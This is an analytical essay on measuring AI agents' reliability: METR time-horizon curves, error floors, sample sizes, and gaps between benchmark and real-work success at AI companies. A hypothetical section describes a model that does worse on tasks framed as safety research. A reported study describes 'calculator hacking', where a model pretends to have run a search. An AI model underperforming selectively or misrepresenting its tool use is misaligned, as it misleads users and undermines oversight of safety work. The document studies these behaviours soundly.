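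Ord had already noticed that people don't follow this curve. In METR's data, their success rate was 50% at an hour and a half and still more than 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so on this curve it would have been 0.4%.

The Weibull curve allows the hazard to change as a task goes on. When its shape parameter, k, is 1, the hazard is constant. When k is below 1, the risk of failure is highest at the start and then declines, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Ord dropped the constant-hazard assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a re-analysis of METR's data found k below 1 for every model. Most models had a k of about 0.6, and people had about 0.37.

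The Weibull parameter k changed little as models improved. This gives METR's expectation some support, because a constant k makes the horizons at all success rates grow at the same rate, as a constant β does in the logistic model. The two models therefore disagree mainly about how long the 99% horizon is now. An error floor is a more serious problem for METR's expectation, because it caps the success rate even on very short tasks, so there is no horizon for success rates above the cap.

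### Opus 4.6 at 99%

The two known points for Claude Opus 4.6 determine the logistic curve (β = 0.60) and the Weibull curve (k = 0.49). The constant-hazard curve needs only the 50% point. The curve in the last row assumes a floor of 2% and passes through both points.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 70 minutes | 18 minutes | 19 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
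| Weibull | 70 minutes | 15 minutes | 7 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Logistic, 2% floor | 70 minutes | 16 minutes | None | None |

The constant-hazard curve gives the longest 99% horizon, but it misses the 80% horizon by more than a factor of three, so it does not fit this model's data. The other three curves give 90% horizons within about three minutes of each other, but their 99% horizons range from 19 seconds to none at all. The curve with a 2% floor on the failure rate has no 99% horizon, and the same is true for any floor above 1%.

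The 99.9% column has little practical meaning, since METR's shortest tasks take people about a second. Even a 19-second horizon falls within the range of the short SWAA tasks, which METR acknowledges are of lower quality than some easy benchmarks outside software. Their lower quality matters a great deal for a 99% horizon, though it hardly affects the long-run trend, which would be much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

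Ord reports a wider gap between the two main curves, with the Weibull's 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic's. The gap in the table is smaller, a factor of less than three, because both curves are forced through the same 50% and 80% points. The logistic fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data. Ord concludes that the data don't show which is right.

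Even if METR is right that all the horizons grow at the same pace, the 99% horizon is far behind the 50% horizon. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take 3.3 years to reach the present 50% horizon on the logistic curve and 3.8 years on the Weibull, but less than two years on the constant-hazard curve.

### What METR found when it varied the analysis

METR's March 2026 note on modeling assumptions shows how easily the slope changes. The mistake that METR corrected that month came from a penalty on steep slopes, a form of regularization. The mistake had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and generally lowered 80% horizons. According to METR, it changed the 80% horizons of earlier models more than their 50% horizons.

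A few failures on very short tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so each failure adds heavily to the loss that the fit minimizes. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success adds ten times as much as one where it predicted 50%. This makes the whole fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

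When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to show only successes on tasks under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled. METR doesn't give 99% horizons for this or its other checks, but the logistic formula supplies them:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes | 70 seconds |
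| One slope shared by all models | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 2 minutes |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours | Just over 2 hours | About 4 minutes |

The 99% horizon varies by a factor of more than 10, while the 50% horizon varies by a factor of 1.6 and the 80% horizon by less than 2. If the 80% horizon doubles and the 50% horizon stays the same, the implied 99% horizon becomes ten times as long. If the 50% horizon doubles and the 80% horizon stays the same, the implied 99% horizon shrinks to a fifth of its length, so a model can appear less reliable on easy tasks merely because it did better on hard ones.

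Noise in the human times flattens the curve because it places tasks at the wrong lengths. If a task labeled as five minutes takes 40, the model's failures on it are counted as failures on a short task. METR estimated the size of the effect by adding more noise, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. The correction raised 80% horizons by roughly 20%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

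METR compared curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results from the other families. The logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best. The logistic with separate slopes, the Weibull and the logistic with a floor were roughly tied for second. Nguyen and Fithian later got the same result on 11 of their 12 measures. The differences in slope between models may therefore be mostly noise, and so may the apparent decline from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6.

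This is the best evidence for METR's expectation of parallel trends, but a shared slope assumes that horizons at every success level grow at the same rate. The test also measures how well a curve predicts results across the whole range of tasks, so the curve that scores best can still be wrong about rare failures. Nguyen and Fithian scored horizons at 50% and 80% success, but not at 99%.

Opus 4.6's 90% horizon of 15 to 18 minutes also lies within their flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where a difference of one or two percentage points in the success rate can change the horizon several-fold.

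Some fits give each model its own slope, but BRIDGE, by Liu and colleagues, gives each task its own. For a 99% chance of success, a model's ability has to exceed a task's difficulty by 4.6 divided by the task's slope, and each unit of difficulty corresponds to a factor of 2.26 in human time. The model would therefore need a 50% horizon about 6.5 times the task's length if the slope were 2, and about 1,800 times its length if the slope were 0.5. A few tasks with low slopes could keep a model below 99% long after it had mastered the others.

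Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated horizons for a task of average difficulty for its length and for a random task of that length. The two horizons are the same at 50% success, but at 80% the random-task horizon is about ten times shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For the newest model in one version of the analysis, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a random task, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes.

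Moss first argued that METR had measured success on the average task, not a random one, and so overstated the 80% horizon tenfold. METR researchers replied that their curve uses the results of all tasks of each length, which brings it closer to measuring success on a random task, and Moss withdrew the original description of their method. A statistician who works with METR agreed that a random task is the right one to measure, but estimated 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss's model probably treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, which would explain part of the gap.

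### Random failures and repeated ones

A success rate also doesn't distinguish tasks a model always fails from tasks it fails only sometimes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin flip, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks, rather than about two thirds.

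If each attempt were an independent coin flip, six attempts would also produce at least one success on 98% of the tasks. GPT-5 would succeed at least once on only about two thirds of them, because more attempts don't help with a task it always fails. Similarly, a system with a 99% success rate might fail at random once in a hundred runs of any task, or it might always fail on one kind of task that makes up 1% of the total. A second attempt would remove nearly all the random failures, if someone can recognize them, but none of the consistent ones. If the failures are consistent, a user whose work includes a lot of that kind of task will see far more than 1% of it fail.

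Repeated failures also suggest another explanation for the Weibull's declining hazard, which Ord pointed out in 2025: tasks may differ in their hazard per minute. Suppose that agents have a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. The hazard on each task is constant, but as tasks get longer, a growing share of those that agents complete have the low hazard, so the average hazard falls.

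In this example, the 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon is 44 minutes. A Weibull curve through those points has a k of 0.59, almost exactly the value Ord reports for AI agents, even though no agent in the example became less likely to fail as its task went on. The true 99% horizon is 1.7 minutes, while the Weibull gives 14 seconds and the logistic 31 seconds. Both estimates are too pessimistic here, but with an error floor they would be too optimistic.

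### How many clean runs a high success rate requires

Measuring reliability directly avoids having to choose a curve, but it takes a lot of data. If a system's failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit mentioned earlier, f ≈ 3/n. Showing a success rate of at least 99% therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, the same number of tasks that METR says it would need in each band. Showing 99.9% takes about 3,000 runs, and 99.99% about 30,000. If one run fails, showing 99.9% takes about 4,700 runs.

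Repeated runs of the same task count for less. If each task gets m runs and the correlation between them is ρ, then approximately:

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, its results imply a correlation of about two thirds between runs on the same task. If rare failures were equally correlated, six runs per task would provide only as much information as 1.4 independent runs. Supporting a claim of 99.9% success would then take about 13,000 runs without a failure, spread over some 2,200 tasks. Tasks from the same family also overlap, so the number of runs needed would be even higher.

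The variety of tasks in a test matters as much as the number of trials. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of task, which makes up 1% of all tasks, and succeeds on all others. A random sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. The system would then get a perfect score however many times the testers reran those 100 tasks.

### What would reveal a floor

METR added a 0.5% floor to the logistic curve's failure rate by multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995. Research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts inspired the number, but METR says it didn't consider the exact value carefully. The change lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 11 and raised its 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 77. The published horizons would therefore look much the same with or without the floor, even though it rules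 out a 99.5% horizon altogether.

The curves do make different predictions for very short tasks. These are the failure rates they imply for Opus 4.6:

| Task length | Logistic | Weibull | Logistic, 2% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7.3% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| 1 minute | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| 6 seconds | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.4% |

The failure rate on the logistic and Weibull curves should drop by a factor of three to four each time tasks become ten times shorter. On the curve with a floor, it levels off. METR's 66 SWAA tasks are too few to show the difference. Even if all of them took six seconds, the logistic curve would predict 0.3 failed tasks and the curve with the floor would predict 1.6. With 600 such tasks, the predictions would be 3 and 14, a large enough gap to detect a 2% floor. Distinguishing the logistic from the Weibull would take several thousand tasks. The longer tasks in METR's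 November 2026 update can't settle this, because they don't measure how often models fail on short ones.

Testers would then need to rerun every failed task, perhaps 50 times, and have someone inspect it. If the system fails every time, the task may be faulty or the system may lack an ability it needs, and the inspection has to establish which. Testers should repair faulty tasks and run them again. If the failures are spread across many sound tasks and rarely recur on the same one, the system has a minimum rate of random errors.

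One model's results would show whether a floor exists now. Testers would have to give the same short tasks to several generations of models to learn whether it lasts. If the failure rate on six-second tasks stayed near 2% while the 50% horizon grew tenfold, the 50% trend could not be used to predict 99% reliability. On the logistic curve with a constant slope of 0.6, the same tenfold growth would cut that failure rate to about a quarter of its earlier level.

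## Whether benchmark trends carry over to real work

Tests on clean, repeated tasks measure how often a system fails under test conditions, but at work the tasks, the instructions and the standard of success are all different. When METR introduced time horizons in 2025, it acknowledged that the real-world meaning of benchmark results was unclear. Even so, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, many people who share METR's time-horizon chart imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

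In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google released data on how well agents do work assigned by the companies' own staff. The data cover only AI research and related engineering, which are close to the software and machine-learning work in METR's suite. If the benchmark trend carries over to any real work, it should carry over to this.

### How OpenAI measured success on delegated work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify each task's outcome and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and it left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

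Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can change the success rate a lot. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes and agents succeed on 46% of the other 70. The published success rate would be 46%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

A second OpenAI report with the same main title followed on 18 November. It used an updated method and gave success rates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

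| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October | Cut in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 30% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 25% |

Success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, but failures fell by less than a third in both groups.

The kind of task affected success more than its length did. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A manager who planned around the 46% average would be too cautious about using agents for monitoring and far too optimistic about using them to write serving code.

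In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded on more than 70% of such tasks when people could step in, compared with 35% without help. The two reports used different methods, so this is only a rough guide.

A researcher may step in to save time or change the request, so an intervention doesn't necessarily mean that the agent would have failed. The unaided success rate is therefore probably lower than it would be if researchers always let the agents finish.

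OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% unaided success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the definition allows human direction. METR's agents work without it, so OpenAI's unaided rates are more comparable to METR's horizons.

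Growth in usage is weaker evidence. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Fortune (2026) described this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher by October, and notes that running time alone is a weak indicator of the quality of the work.

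Google reached a more cautious conclusion about its own research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Google's internal success rates correspond to an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes, according to a comparison Ramez Naam published in November.

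Complaints from users outside the company are harder to interpret. Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, reported that some people found Gemini 4 disappointing in real-world use despite its impressive scores, and that Google disputed this. Such reports can't be compared with benchmark results without a count of attempts and failures.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

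Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Naam compares two estimates of the 80% horizon. One comes from the success rates inside OpenAI and Google. The other is a METR time horizon converted from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the common scale for benchmarks.

For each company's own models, the converted horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam also estimated the converted horizon of the best models available on 1 September. It was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of 12 and 9 minutes, and the other horizons follow from those:

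| 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Converted from the company's own models | 6.6 hours (33 times) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
| AI 2027 scenario | 22 hours (111 times) | 17 hours (114 times) |
| Converted from the best models on 1 September | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |

The table assumes that Naam used the same internal horizon in every comparison. AI 2027 is a scenario of very fast AI progress written by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

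OpenAI's published figures give a similar internal horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the time bands are 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter tasks and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer ones. A logistic curve through the October success rates at those two lengths has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

The 80% figure is an extrapolation, because both success rates are below 50%. It extends the curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes, and the last section showed how much such estimates depend on the slope. The 50% horizon is more reliable. METR had already estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, so benchmark horizons were also well above OpenAI's internal one at 50% success.

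### Possible reasons for the gap

Critics replied that the Epoch index might be the wrong measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some delegated tasks might be impossible. METR's way of timing people could also explain much of the gap.

The conversion from index scores to time horizons is very sensitive to errors in the scores. In Ho and colleagues' formula, each additional index point multiplies the horizon by about 1.17, so an error of five points changes it by a factor of 2.2. Naam also applied the formula to models that came out after it was fitted and had longer horizons than the models used to fit it.

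Naam's figures can be checked against METR's own results, which put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 70 minutes in February. METR most recently estimated that the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rate, it would have reached about 4.4 hours by 1 September, a sixth of Naam's 26.7 hours. The index conversion therefore seems to inflate Naam's largest ratios. But 4.4 hours is still 22 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 29 times Google's, so the choice of index can't explain most of the gap.

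The ratios of 133 and 177 compare internal work with the best models from any company, while the ratios of 33 and 41 compare OpenAI and Google with their own models. If Anthropic is ahead, as suggested, that might explain why the first two ratios are about four times as large as the other two, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41.

Anthropic's agents may still do better on real work than OpenAI's. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the underlying ratings. The figure is a share of all that research and development, weighted by human time, whereas OpenAI's is a success rate on delegated tasks. A company could have a high success rate and a low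 share if its staff delegated very little.

METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. However, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an internal horizon for Anthropic, and Naam criticizes the company for this.

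Impossible tasks could matter more. A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work that cannot work, or to finish something that depends on data nobody has. If the share of such tasks is q, then:

recorded success = (1 − q) × success on possible tasks

Benchmark builders try to remove impossible tasks, so a fair comparison would remove them from the company data too. The next table removes them from OpenAI's October figures, assuming they make up the same share of tasks in both time bands.

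| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4 hours 8 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5 hours 39 minutes | 77 minutes |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the others would be almost five times as long. That share isn't absurd, since OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro to be broken even though people had built those tasks to be solvable. But it can't be that high for every kind of work, because agents succeeded on 79% of the monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those were impossible.

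The uncorrected rate is often the more useful one for someone deciding whether to delegate, because people rarely know in advance which requests are impossible. It also matters whether the classifier counts it as a failure when an agent correctly reports that an idea doesn't work, since a researcher might consider that a good result.

The largest correction may come from how METR and OpenAI determine human task times. METR times people who have relevant skills but are new to the project. OpenAI's bands use an estimate of human effort, and if that estimate assumes one of its own researchers is doing the work, a one-hour task in OpenAI's bands is much harder than a one-hour task on METR's chart. In METR's comparison on its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Multiplying OpenAI's 12 minutes by those factors gives 1 to 3.6 hours, which would reduce the 33-fold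 gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold.

That comparison rests on a handful of software issues, and the classifier may not have assumed an experienced insider. But the effect is large enough that Naam's ratios can't be used to measure how much benchmarks exaggerate until we know whose hours OpenAI counted.

Real work may also have a stricter standard of success. When project maintainers judged Claude Sonnet 4.5's fixes, its time horizon was about a sixth as long as under automatic tests. It is unclear which standard OpenAI's classifier is closer to. The measured success rate would be lower if researchers rejected working code for being badly written, and higher if the classifier accepted an agent's own report of success.

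These corrections overlap, so multiplying them would count some effects twice. For example, a newcomer takes longer partly because the unwritten standards are unfamiliar. Still, two or three of the corrections, at plausible sizes, would account for a 33-fold gap. The gap is therefore weak evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, but strong evidence that a benchmark horizon of six hours doesn't mean an agent can reliably do six hours of an employee's work.

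### Whether the gap is growing

A constant gap between benchmark and real-work horizons would only delay a forecast. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. If that continued, the delay would keep growing.

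OpenAI's figures for March and October don't establish whether benchmark trends carry over to real work. One can fit a separate curve for each month, or assume that success falls with task length at the same rate in both months. For the second method, the table uses the average of the two months' slopes.

| Method | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time at 80% |
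|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Shared slope | 37 minutes to 2 hours 30 minutes | 7 to 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With separate slopes, the 80% horizon hardly grew and Naam's claim looks right, but with a shared slope, it doubled about as fast as METR's horizons. Both rows use the same four success rates. Two bands per month can't show which method is better, and rounding or a few misclassified sessions could change a slope noticeably. A shared slope predicted results best on METR's own tasks, which is some reason to prefer the second row, but not a strong one, because delegated work may behave differently.

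The 50% horizon doubled every 5.0 months when fitted with separate slopes and every 3.5 months with a shared slope. On these figures, real work improved at roughly the benchmark pace in the range of success rates where OpenAI has data. The evidence for a widening gap comes from success rates outside that range.

Changes in what people delegate affect all these estimates. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so its figures don't isolate improvements in the models. In September it reported that its staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a human accounts for the added length, but the tasks within each group may also have become harder. A researcher who once gave agents only routine three-hour jobs might now give them three-hour jobs that require an understanding of the whole system. The success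 rate would then rise more slowly than the agents improved.

The mix of tasks can also shift toward work that agents already do well. OpenAI found notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring runs, the work on which they succeed most often. Suppose staff delegate only monitoring and serving code, with success rates of 79% and 25%. If the share of monitoring rises from 20% to 40%, overall success rises from 36% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved. That rise is almost half the increase OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks. Any real effect of a changing mix could be smaller or larger, and estimating it would require success rates for each kind of work in both months.

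Researchers also learn which requests agents handle well and how to phrase them, so fewer of the tasks a company delegates to agents fail. Fixed benchmarks don't measure this gain in reliability. The gain is real, but for forecasting purposes it is a one-time improvement that may not keep pace with improvements in the models.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of agents' output at OpenAI in August. The 46% success rate therefore applies to tasks that researchers thought worth handing over, and agents would probably do worse on a random sample of all their work.

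### Tidy tasks and tasks that need judgment

Naam attributes much of the gap to benchmark builders' preference for tasks that a program can score, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. METR found that models improved about as fast on its messier tasks, but this doesn't fully address his objection because a program scored those tasks too.

Kinniment and colleagues gave models tasks that called for judgment, to cover more of what researchers do. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is a good test of the objection because it is part of ordinary AI research, requires deciding what is worth measuring, and has no answer key.

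Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, links this weakness to companies' use of reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the study that measured reliability separately from accuracy, welcomed the more creative evaluations. Kapoor was not surprised by the models' results on open-ended work and called for much more research.

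Finding no useful designs still leaves the true success rate uncertain. By the rule of three, zero successes in 30 independent attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 10%.

Interviews at OpenAI suggest a similar weakness in practice. According to The Rundown AI, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that the agents' judgment improved within a few months, although the evidence is only the researchers' impressions.

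The differences don't depend only on whether a program can check the result. A program can check whether code that serves a model to users runs at the required speed, yet agents succeeded on only a quarter of that work. Such code has to fit into a large private system, and the agent may lack information that the system's engineers take for granted. A benchmark that supplies all the relevant information in the task description wouldn't measure this difficulty, even if it tested the same programming skill.

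### How the stated purpose of a task could change the failure rate

Failure rates could also differ between requests for the same kind of work. Suppose a model completes 16% of a set of difficult coding tasks when it is told they are research on making models more capable, but only 10% of the same tasks when it is told they are research on AI safety.

The safety framing would then remove more than a third of the completed tasks, a drop of 0.54 in log-odds. On METR's suite, where each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by about 0.6, a drop of that size would nearly halve the time horizon. At METR's latest pace, that equals about three months of lost progress, even though neither the model nor the skill the task requires would have changed.

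Someone who used such a model only for safety research would see a weaker result and have no reason to suspect that the instructions caused it. A benchmark that worded every task in the same neutral way would not reveal the gap either.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed practically no such gap. A company that had checked the older model could reasonably have concluded that framing made no difference, and would have been wrong about the newer one. The relation between a benchmark score and success in a particular use can change from one model to the next, so it is unsafe to measure it once and apply the same correction to every later score.

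### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The simplest way to keep the delegated work constant is to give different models the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

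Because users were randomly assigned a model and the task was fixed, differences in task choice or user skill should not systematically favor the newer model. The pilot includes human help, as most real use does. But it covers only one task, which has a measurable goal, and it measures speed-up rather than failure rate. Repeating the experiment on tasks drawn from actual work, and recording how many attempts fail to reach an acceptable result, would give more direct evidence about reliability.

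A fuller study would start with a random sample of the tasks that staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic delegated in one month. The companies would save each task with its instructions, files and software, so that researchers could run several generations of models on it under identical conditions. The proposed explanations for Naam's gap lead to different results:

| Explanation | Measurement | Result that would support it |
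|---|---|---|
| The index conversion is wrong | Run the same models directly on METR's tasks | 80% horizons far below the converted ones |
| Anthropic is ahead | Run all three companies' models on the saved tasks | Much longer horizons for Anthropic's models |
| Some tasks are impossible | Ask experts to attempt a random sample of the tasks | Experts fail a large share as well |
| The human times differ | Time both employees and skilled newcomers | Newcomers take many times as long |
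| Staff delegate harder work over time | Compare growth on the saved tasks with growth in live use | Faster growth on the saved tasks |

People who don't know which model did the work would have to judge the results by the original researcher's standard. If the gap nearly disappeared after these corrections, benchmark horizons would be a usable guide to real research, as long as forecasters converted newcomers' hours to employees' hours. If a gap remained and was larger for newer models, Naam would be right that progress is faster on benchmarks than in real work.

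The sample should include short tasks as well as long ones. The dispute is about the task length at which success reaches 80%, but OpenAI's figures for the two longer bands lie between 13% and 46%. A few hundred tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would show that length directly, without assuming a slope.

Companies have reasons to keep such tasks private, as Anthropic's redactions show. An outside group with access could run the study and publish only the success rates, how long the tasks take people, and the number of attempts for each kind of work. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies regularly publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their research. These figures could be included if the companies agreed to count successes and hours the same way.

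## How to project a failure rate for a particular use

AI companies publish few failure rates from real work, so someone who needs one for a particular use has to estimate it and project it forward. The accuracy of such projections is hard to judge because nearly all scored AI forecasts are about benchmark results.

### How past forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people, Todd included, had expected slower progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted a top score on FrontierMath of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The top score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most other forecasters had predicted even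 lower scores on both tests.

Todd's forecast score of 32% implies a failure rate of 68%, about 11 times the best model's actual rate of 6%. Part of the difference may come from errors in the test. Epoch AI has found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and correcting them would change the scores.

Todd gives two main reasons for the early misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the faster trend and the older one. Todd also thought too much in percentage points and did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as one from 10% to 20% (0.71 and 0.81 in log-odds). Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

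Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of a value between about 15 and 40 hours. That forecast also soon looked too low, and by 5 March Cotra expected more than 100 hours. METR's suite at the time had no tasks over 30 hours, so it could not have confirmed the new forecast. A forecaster who expects rapid progress therefore needs a test that can still measure the models when the forecast falls due.

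Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, against a result of 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. The OSWorld error is proportionally larger when measured in failures, since the forecast implied a failure rate of 40% and the actual rate was 27%.

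### A scored forecast of misbehavior in use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI scored forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave in real ChatGPT conversations. They took recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful text or deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, the researchers measured how often each kind occurred in real conversations. Most of these categories are not failures to complete a task, though fabricated facts comes close.

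The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000 messages, that means a forecast of about 7 or 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

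For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the categories where forecasts matter most.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on users' earlier conversations with GPT-5.4. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less than test conditions, at least from one release to the next.

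### Predicting results on untested tasks

Many uses have no benchmark of their own, so forecasters have to infer the failure rate from results on other tasks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works using WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks.

They used a form of item response theory that models several abilities, and estimated the difficulty of the questions from the results of 55 models. For each of the other 10 models, the method chose 16 questions one at a time, each the most informative given the answers so far. It then predicted the model's scores on 112 tasks from which it had seen none of that model's answers. The mean error was under 7 percentage points, and under 6 with 128 questions.

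An error of that size matters little when ranking the models in WILD, which range from a half-billion-parameter model to large commercial systems. If two models score 50% and 80% on a task, errors of 7 points will not reverse their order. But if the forecast failure rate is 1% and the true rate is 7 points higher, the system fails eight times as often as forecast. A useless forecast can also have a small error in percentage points. For example, a forecast of no failures is off by only one point if the system fails 1% of the time.

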